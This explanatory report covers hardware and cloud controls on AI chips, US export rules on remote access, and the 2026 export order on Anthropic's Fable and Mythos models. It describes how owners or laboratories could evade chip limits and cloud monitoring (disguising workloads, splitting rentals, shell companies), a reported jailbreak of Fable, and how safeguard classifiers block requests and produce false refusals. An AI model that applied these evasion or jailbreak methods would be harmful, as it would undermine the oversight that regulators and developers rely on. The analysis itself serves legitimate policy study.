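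Ma and Forzani designed these controls to restrain an AI system that misbehaves, and a smuggler might tolerate them. If smuggled chips run at a fifth of their normal speed, five do the work of one unrestricted chip, and each may still be worth buying. At 1% of normal speed, a buyer needs a hundred to do the same work. But a hospital whose permit has lapsed because of a clerical error is far better off if its computer slows down than if it stops working.

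### Limits on linking chips

A licence that covers all computing applies equally to a small company and a weapons laboratory. Limits on linking chips together instead target large training runs, in which thousands of chips must exchange data constantly.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes two versions. In the first, the manufacturer assembles a fixed pod of chips that communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. In the second, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it connects to and accepts no more than a set number, which a regulator can raise or lower. The fixed pod is simpler, but chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the owner needs an authorised way to replace them.

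*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a pod of 128 chips with enough outside bandwidth to send text but not the updates used in training. A pod that wrote 100,000 words a second would send less than 1 megabyte a second. To train a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) across several pods, each pod would have to share an update for every parameter, or 200 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. At 1 gigabyte a second, one exchange would take 200 seconds, and ordinary training needs an exchange every few seconds.

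Newer training methods exchange data much less often. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained across several continents, synchronised once every 38 minutes, according to Ansari. At that interval, a 200-second exchange would add only about 9% to the training time. It is unclear whether such methods can produce models as good as the best ones. But each improvement makes the limit less effective, and a regulator cannot keep tightening it without eventually disrupting permitted uses.

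The limit also does not prevent harmful uses that fit inside one pod. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new task, typically takes less than 1% of the computing needed for the original training. An army could adapt an existing model and run it on 128 chips without reaching the limit.

### FlexHEG

Each of these tools enforces one kind of rule, but a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, could enforce many, and its operators could change the rules after sale. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. Their design puts the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much smaller chip called the guarantee processor.

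The enclosure protects both chips from tampering by their owner. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, a self-contained circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the key the device uses to sign its statements. The circuit can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. It is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all data and instructions passing in either direction. It encrypts what leaves, signs statements about what the chip has done, and blocks operations that break any rules in its firmware.

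Suppose a rule forbids training a model above a certain size without a permit. The guarantee processor on each device counts the operations in a training run and sends a signed total to the others. Together they can certify that the run stayed below the threshold, without revealing the exact count or anything about the model. If the run reaches the threshold and the owner has no permit, the processors stop it.

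Petrie and colleagues suggest that each processor should block its chip unless it installs a firmware update about every three months, so the design includes a form of licensing. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments could control the rules.

The enclosure may be the hardest part to build. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. It also has to avoid false alarms. If one enclosure in a thousand wrongly detected tampering each year, a cluster of 10,000 would have ten false alarms a year. Each might interrupt a training run, and would also destroy an expensive chip if the response were to blow the fuses.

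### What exists today

In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of twenty hardware tools. The table shows the ratings for the tools discussed here, along with what is now on sale. "Research needed" means the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Tool | What exists | What is missing | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation and signed firmware | Both are on current Nvidia AI chips | Protection against an owner with a well-equipped laboratory | Near-term for commercial security, research needed against hostile states |
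| Counting operations | The H100 has performance counters, designed for debugging | Counters that the owner cannot alter | Research needed |
| Chip licensing and off-switches | Intel On Demand, and published designs for AI chips | A prototype on an AI chip, and a new chip generation for built-in switches | Research needed |
| Linking limits | Encrypted links between chips | A cap that the owner cannot raise | Near-term for limits outside the chip, speculative for limits inside it |
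| FlexHEG | Open-source security processors | An enclosure suited to AI chips | Research needed |

Nvidia's products have changed since the sources behind these ratings appeared. Ansari wrote that the protected mode on Nvidia's chips, which encrypts data while the chip is using it, did not yet work across several chips. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, and Nvidia says the Vera Rubin chips are in full production. Encrypted links could support a linking limit, because a regulator could control which chips receive the keys. However, Nvidia built them to protect customers' data, and customers who want that protection have no reason to attack the system, unlike customers trying to evade a limit.

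Licensing could arrive sooner in a weaker form. Petrie had earlier proposed a version that relies on the security features of existing chips and needs only new firmware, but he warns that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point could defeat it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that one version of a FlexHEG could be ready to add to existing chips in less than two years.

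Building strong protection into the chips themselves would take much longer. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to do the work, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the new chips would be in use. If firms started now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and all chips sold before the new ones were ready would lack the protection.

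### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict one use of a mass-market chip. In early 2021 gamers could not find graphics cards, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people then earned by using computers to solve puzzles. In February Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. The company sold separate cards to miners, and from May it added the limiter to new units of several faster models.

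Nvidia's mining limiter first failed within weeks, when the company released a driver that removed it from some cards by mistake. By May 2022, fifteen months after the launch, miners had overcome it completely. Ethereum stopped using mining only four months later, so the limiter did slow many cards for much of the time between its launch and the end of Ethereum mining.

It is harder to tell whether gamers benefited. The RTX 3060 had a list price of $329 but sold for far more throughout 2021. Ethereum's price roughly doubled between February and May, so a card mining at half speed in May could earn about as much as an unrestricted card had in February. The limiter also did not affect the older cards that miners already owned. It did not slow games, but gamers who mined when not playing earned less, and their cards were worth less to miners buying second-hand.

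Nvidia's limiter had to detect a particular use, so miners could get around it by switching to another cryptocurrency or changing their software. Chip licensing would avoid this weakness because a licence meter counts all work alike. But with either system, one mistake by the manufacturer or one flaw in a widely used design could unlock a whole product line. People would also gain more from finding such a flaw in AI chips, because a single AI chip costs as much as dozens of gaming cards.

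### When the owner is the attacker

Most chip security protects the owner from outsiders, but under licensing the owner may be the attacker. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that even adversaries would be bound by the controls built into the chips they use, which is true only if the controls survive attempts to remove them. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from current processors with inexpensive equipment, so a valid signature from an adversary's hardware may prove little.

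Petrie proposes making an attacker repeat the work thousands of times by scattering up to 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. Each block would have its own permit check and control a small but essential function, such as routing data. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging those functions. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari thinks the blocks would be larger than this once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disrupt its voltage.

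The security a chip needs depends on who owns it. Ansari expects a commercial firm to look mainly for mistakes in the software, which existing methods can largely prevent. A well-funded criminal group could attack selected chips physically. A state with a specialist laboratory could probably alter any one chip, but altering thousands individually would be implausibly expensive. Ansari thinks a state would pose a greater danger by inserting a flaw during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then contain it.

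Inspectors could look for such flaws by taking finished devices apart. In Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the proposal is to test one device in a thousand, chosen at random, and compare detailed images of some of them with the approved design. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of picking at least one would be

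$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

With 3,000 altered devices it would be 95%. A smuggler who needed only a hundred would have a 90% chance of escaping the sample.

CNAS would accept a lock that a determined owner can break, provided that breaking it leaves permanent marks and inspectors sometimes visit. That may suit a data centre in Malaysia, but it does not help with a chip in a Chinese military laboratory, because American inspectors will not be allowed in.

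### Who controls the permits

Buyers have reasons to distrust a chip that needs a foreign government's permission to run. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let government agencies listen in if they showed they had authority. Concerns about privacy and weaknesses in the technology kept it from being widely adopted. Ukraine's experience with Starlink shows that even an ally may face sudden limits. Ansari says the main objection to remote shut-off is political, and points out that the IAEA, often a model for AI agreements, cannot switch off a country's reactors.

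An open design partly answers this objection. If the guarantee processor's design is public, buyers can search it for hidden functions, then compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips to check that the manufacturer followed it. For countries that still do not trust each other, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc. The device would lock if their outputs disagreed, so neither bloc could secretly approve a forbidden operation. Either could still stop the device by making its processor disagree.

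Sharing the authority's signing key involves a similar choice. Suppose five governments each hold part of the key and any three can issue a permit. No government can cut off a buyer alone, because the other four can still sign. A thief would have to steal three parts. If all five had to sign, theft would be harder, but any one government could shut down every chip by not signing. If any one could sign, no single government could cut off a buyer, but one that was careless or friendly to the buyer could license smuggled chips. The United States might also refuse to share control over its export policy, particularly with countries that import the chips.

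Shared control does not prevent accidents. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would be disabled permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places. He also recommends permits that last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop a data centre at once, and emergency delivery by satellite link or hand-carried storage device. In his main design, however, a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a blackout, a hospital or electricity company would need new permits before its chips could run, even if the old ones had not expired, and the blackout might also have cut its connection to the authority.

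*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that governments would need extremely high confidence in such tools before they lifted existing controls on an adversary. It suggests that governments are more likely to be persuaded not to extend controls to third countries if chips diverted from there could be located and switched off. Controls were not extended to Malaysia until November 2026. Malaysian data centres might have accepted chips with an American-controlled permit to avoid the new licence requirement, but no such chips were available.

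## Monitoring who rents AI chips in the cloud

Location checks, inspections and permits all apply to the chip, but a company can use a chip without possessing it. Suppose a Chinese laboratory's engineers in Beijing rent servers in the Johor data centre over the internet. They send their programs and data to Malaysia and download the finished model as a file. The chips never leave the approved building, so they still reply to the landmark server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, and an inspector would find every serial number in place.

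Until November 2026, American export rules largely did not cover cloud rentals of AI chips. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a guide by the law firm Wiley. Supercomputer buyers faced stricter terms in the 1990s, when a standard security plan required permission before a remote user could load or run a program.

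According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS's November 2023 licence requirement covered chips sent to Chinese-owned companies abroad. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them all to a Chinese company.

### What the rule covers

BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre that they know will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent is based in one of these places. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and whether it serves the customer directly or through an intermediary. But the rule only controls exports, so it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

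The rule measures volume in total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 performs roughly $10^{15}$, or 1,000 trillion, 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about

$$1{,}000 \times 16 = 16{,}000$$

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it provides these customers with more than about 750 H100s. Sites count together if they share work and data over a network as a single system. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not exempt them.

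A data centre already serving such customers above the threshold has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions", which could cut off its supply of new chips. BIS reviews applications case by case.

Exporters and data centres must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Exporters that use the exemption for American-owned companies in Malaysia and the other four higher-risk countries must file reports. BIS had already asked for more detail on chips sold to China itself. Its January 2026 rule requires exporters to list intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. BIS can check these names against its own intelligence,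 whereas due diligence leaves most of the judgement to the seller.

The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and threatens them with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. That gives Malaysia a reason to check its data centres even if they bring in a lot of investment.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is unusual: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," said a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

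The rule's legal basis may also face a challenge. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". Nvidia is applying the rule worldwide, but supports efforts in Congress to give the rule explicit authority in law.

### The first weeks

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary published on 5 December. That is a large effect for little more than two weeks. But delayed business may return if BIS grants licences, and many financing deals in Malaysia had stopped before the rule.

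*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), describes suppliers and investors holding back from anything related to China. A cloud company that turns away every customer with a Chinese connection avoids the cost of checking them. Some customers may therefore lose access to chips that the rule would have let them rent.

Chinese laboratories had used overseas data centres to access Nvidia chips they could not import. Unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that one of these laboratories, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule may not cut off all access, because Moonshot could still rent below the threshold or use a data centre that obtains a licence.

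SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run their finished models overseas. The rule counts chips for both tasks the same way, but running a model is easier to divide among small sites because each group of servers can answer its own users.

### Checking the customer

Avellar and Grunewald describe four ways to check customers and what they do with their chips. Writing before the November rule, they said that comparing a customer's declared use with its business might become relevant to cloud providers if the US government began to regulate cloud access.

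| Check | What the checker compares | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced know-your-customer check | The customer's owners with lists of restricted companies | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audit of those checks | The seller's checks with BIS guidance | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business check | The declared use with the customer's actual business | Low | Not invasive |
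| Capacity audit | The computing power supplied to each customer with what the rules allow | Medium | Relatively invasive |

In an enhanced know-your-customer check, the seller uses specialised software to search corporate filings for hidden owners. Suppose a company in Singapore asks to rent 2,000 H100s from a data centre. The filings show that the company belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which belongs to a technology group in Shenzhen. The data centre needs a licence, even though the customer's address is in Singapore.

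Avellar and Grunewald warn that this check screens buyers before an export and cannot monitor them afterwards. That is less of a problem for a cloud provider, which bills its customers regularly and can repeat the check at each contract renewal. But a company can move its headquarters. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025. If a company's parent moves as well, the rule may no longer apply, even though the same engineers may be doing the same work.

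The size of an order can be a clue to a front company. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, renting 10,000 chips for 90 days costs 43.2 million dollars. If the customer is three months old and has two employees, the provider should ask where the money comes from. The provider would lose that revenue by turning the customer away, so an independent audit of its checks is useful.

Checking a company's line of business matters because BIS exempts commercial recommender systems. A company that claims the exemption but has no shop, video service or social network probably isn't training a recommender. The check is much weaker for a group such as Alibaba, which runs large online shops and also trains language models, so its business is consistent with either use.

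### Auditing capacity

A capacity audit can work much like nuclear material accountancy. The auditor starts with the number of chips in the building and works out how many chip-hours they could have supplied, then subtracts everything the operator can explain:

$$\text{unexplained} = \text{available} - \text{rented} - \text{own use} - \text{idle or under repair}$$

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. Suppose it records 17 million as rented to customers who need no licence, none as its own use, and 3 million as idle or under repair. The remaining 1.6 million chip-hours equal about 740 chips running continuously for the 90 days, which is almost enough to reach the threshold if the chips are H100s.

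An operator could hide the gap by recording busy chips as idle. The auditor can check these records against the electricity supply, because an idle chip uses only a fraction of the power of a busy one. However, a capacity audit does not expose a customer who rents under a false identity, because all of that customer's chip-hours appear in the accounts.

### What chip-hours can show

Chip-hours also give an estimate of how much computing a customer has done. If $N$ chips each perform up to $R$ operations a second, and the customer uses a share $u$ of that capacity for $t$ seconds, the total is

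$$C = N \times R \times u \times t$$

For 10,000 chips at $10^{15}$ operations a second and 40% utilisation over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, this gives

$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.776 \times 10^6 \approx 3 \times 10^{25}$$

For comparison, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China released in December 2024, has 37 billion parameters active for each token (piece of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its main training run took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly a ninth of the total in the example.

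The provider knows the number of chips and the rental period from its billing records, but may have to estimate utilisation. The total computation would be about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations at 20% utilisation and about $4.7 \times 10^{25}$ at 60%. This total is an upper limit on the size of any one job, because the customer could have trained one large model on all 10,000 chips or a hundred models on 100 chips each.

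Even a perfect count of operations doesn't show what a job is for, because a medical model and a military one could require the same number. Counting also wouldn't detect someone who misuses a model hosted by another company, since that person need not rent any chips.

Within the threshold, a laboratory could rent 750 chips of this kind and, at 40% utilisation, do as much computing as DeepSeek-V3's main training run in about 127 days. The limit is a serious obstacle to training a much larger model quickly, but less of one for a laboratory that can wait.

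### Recognising the kind of work

A cloud provider can learn about a customer's work from the pattern of their activity. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers already have most of the information needed to estimate how much computing a job used and whether it was training a model or running one. These estimates don't require reading the customer's data or code. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, already collects figures on power and chip activity.

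| Signal | Training a large model | Running a model for users |
|---|---|---|
| Chip activity | High and steady for days or weeks | Rises and falls with demand |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy, in regular bursts | Usually lighter |
| Traffic with the internet | Little after the training data arrives | Constant requests and replies |
| Power use | Many chips rise and fall together | Less synchronised |

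Power use alone can indicate which program a computer is running. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tried to identify scientific programs from the electricity used by a rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They reported precision and recall of up to 95%, meaning that when their method named a program it was right up to 95% of the time, and that it found up to 95% of the program's runs.

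In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen, Weiss and colleagues (2022) set the harder task of identifying which of 26 types of neural network an AI job involved. They published records of more than 3,000 jobs from a university computing centre, including each job's chip activity, memory use and power use. Their best initial method was right about nine times in ten.

These results are impressive, but they came from familiar programs whose users had no reason to hide anything. A laboratory trying to avoid detection could add pointless calculations to disguise the pattern. If these took up 20% of its chips' time, a 90-day job would last about 112 days and cost 25% more, which some laboratories would probably pay. With 90% accuracy, a provider would also wrongly flag about 100 of every 1,000 lawful jobs.

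The categories are also becoming less distinct. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so the chips spend much of the training run doing the same work as when they serve users. Traditional recommender systems look different from language models because they spend much of their time looking up entries in huge tables, but some newer ones use the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. A provider may therefore struggle to tell from power and traffic whether a Chinese retailer is training an exempt recommender or a language model that needs a licence.

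### Split jobs, shell companies and privacy

A laboratory could try to stay below the threshold by renting from several providers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, it would have 7,000 chips, and no provider would see more than a tenth of them. It might train one model across all ten sites, using methods that exchange data less often. The sites would then arguably be linked, but the individual providers might not know.

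One remedy is a central register to which providers would report every customer above a much lower level, say 100 chips. Adding up the totals for each ultimate parent company would reveal the laboratory's 7,000 chips. But Asian data centres may not want to give the US government a list of their customers, and local law may forbid it. Malaysia could instead keep its own register and tell BIS only about customers whose combined total exceeded the threshold.

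A register does not help if the laboratory uses ten shell companies with different apparent owners. Investigators would have to look for other connections, such as shared bank accounts, staff or login addresses. A provider could also require its customers to say whether they resell capacity, and to whom.

Unlike chip sellers, cloud providers can stop the service at any moment. A manufacturer loses control of a server once a reseller ships it to China, but a cloud provider that discovers its tenant is a front can close the account the same day, much as SpaceX can disconnect a Starlink terminal. The laboratory behind the front then loses any unfinished work it has not saved elsewhere, though it keeps any model it has already downloaded. Closing accounts only works if the provider wants to act, and a small data centre that earns most of its income from one tenant may prefer not to know who the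 tenant is.

Honest customers have reason to worry about monitoring even if nobody reads their data. Chip-hours and power use can show when a company is training a new model and how much it is spending on it. Some of the largest cloud providers develop their own AI models, so they would be collecting this information about their competitors. Encryption hides the customer's data and code, but the provider can still see how busy the chips are.

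The provider could limit this by having software analyse the records, report only suspicious cases and delete the rest after a fixed period. An independent auditor could then question those customers, who might show the auditor more than they would show a competitor. This would also protect some lawful customers that the software flagged by mistake, but it would slow investigations.

### A blanket control with exceptions

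The remote-access requirement is narrower than a refusal to sell chips to a whole region. It lets any company rent up to the threshold, exempts recommender systems and allows BIS to approve larger rentals. A Thai data centre with no Chinese customers would not need a licence under this part of the rule.

But the requirement depends mainly on where the customer has its headquarters. A provider would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese hospital group training a model to read X-rays, just as it would for a Chinese weapons contractor. The requirement is therefore a blanket control on a class of buyers, with a size limit and one exception for use. The separate licence requirement for Thailand and the other four higher-risk countries is broader still, because the Thai data centre is not exempt even if it monitors its customers carefully.

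BIS could still use its case-by-case review to narrow the remote-access requirement. For example, it could license the hospital's provider on condition that an auditor checks the hospital's usage records and the provider cuts off service if the hospital breaks the terms. These conditions would be easier to enforce than conditions on a sale, because the hospital would never own the chips. If BIS refuses nearly all such applications, providers will monitor their customers mainly to enforce a ban.

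## Access checks on AI models and the June 2026 export order

Companies that use a hosted AI model send requests to the developer's servers and get back only answers, so the developer can check who is asking, read what they ask and refuse to answer. This gives it closer control than any seller of chips has, because companies that rent AI chips run their own programs on them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department nonetheless put two hosted models under export controls, and their developer, the American company Anthropic, withdrew them worldwide for 18 days.

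In *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system for AI models. The order and its withdrawal are well documented, but the claim that they created a licensing system is partly an inference.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was available to the public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks.

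Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

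Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains why checking people as they log in would not have been enough. Many customers use a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. If a bank in Boston has built Fable into software for its 3,000 employees, Anthropic sees one account belonging to an American bank and cannot tell which employee typed a question or what that person's nationality is.

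Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic said it understood the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave the details. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, could write the same demonstration.

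Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown is more sympathetic to the government, writing in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence services. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, so a much broader bypass than Amazon's would have been serious.

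### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment for particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular AI model.

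The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground is a poor fit because the order applied equally to people with no link to military intelligence or those countries.

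It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. This "deemed export" requires a "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who receives an answer never sees the model's source code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. BIS had long treated cloud computing as outside its rules, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still pending in Congress when Lutnick sent his letter.

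The Commerce Department could reply that access to a model amounts to release, because a rival can use the model's answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing this to sharing the compiled version of a program, which is the version a computer runs. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the compiled version as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

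No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in June to set the order aside, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case once the models were back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. (Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticism of the order is not neutral.)

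### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his department had assessed the "diversion risks" and he had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. Mythos had fewer safeguards than the other model but returned first, presumably because the government could identify everyone who would use it.

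Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. In it, he also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or appeal.

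Before the return, Anthropic also trained a new safeguard that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick is quoted attributing the decision to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests that something had changed. But if the researchers thought that highly of the old safeguards, the new one may not fully explain why he changed his mind, and the commitments may have mattered as much.

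The government replaced a nearly worldwide restriction with conditional supply in less than three weeks. Nuclear suppliers and computer makers took years to negotiate comparable terms, but they did so before the sale. Fable's customers had already built the model into their work when they lost access to it.

### Licensing without a published rule

An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing". Officials reportedly finished the details in early August but did not publish them, according to Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress). Conner says it is unclear, among other things, which models the scheme covers and whether it prevents companies from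 sharing models with foreign governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the scheme (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

The best evidence that the scheme is compulsory in practice is OpenAI's release of its GPT-5.6 models. On 26 June the company, which makes ChatGPT, said it was releasing them first to a small group of partners at the government's request. It did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

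The government asked for a limit, OpenAI agreed, and the government later approved a wider release. It is unclear what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Conner thinks OpenAI was bound to draw a lesson from the action against Anthropic. That is plausible, but he is a critic of the administration and cites no statement from OpenAI to support it. Mayer Brown reads BIS's action more narrowly, as a response to the hacking abilities of particular models rather than a claim of authority over AI models in general.

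### One model, two products

Anthropic kept the two-product arrangement after the order ended. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says the two again share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes.

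An AI developer can remove some safeguards for approved users and keep others. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version of Mythos 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones, according to SecurityBrief Asia. A vaccine laboratory could then ask detailed questions about viruses but would get no more help than the public with breaking into a computer.

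An AI model's developer can make supply conditional in a way that chip sellers cannot, because it can check the customer once and then check the use at every request. Anthropic can also change the terms remotely overnight, as SpaceX can with Starlink.

### How classifiers work

Most of the difference between Fable and Mythos comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and the model's answers for signs of danger. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and reviews past conversations for patterns of misuse.

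A classifier has to judge intent from text, which is difficult in cybersecurity because a company that wants to repair its software and a thief who wants to break into it may both ask a model to find the flaws. Anthropic therefore sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may get some of these requests answered without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic puts Amazon's technique in this category. A "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks, would be far worse.

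Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and the classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags will be false alarms. Passing flagged requests to a weaker model harms innocent users less than refusing to answer or closing their accounts.

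The best published measurements concern an earlier system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested an Anthropic model on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. Adding classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added about 24% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, and 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four got answers to all eight forbidden questions, and one of those four had found a universal jailbreak.

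Testers had not found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026. According to Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours looking for one before the launch. The company expects somebody to find one eventually. It gave no rate of false refusals for Fable, but said the safety margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. It also said the classifier it added after the order flagged harmless coding requests more often.

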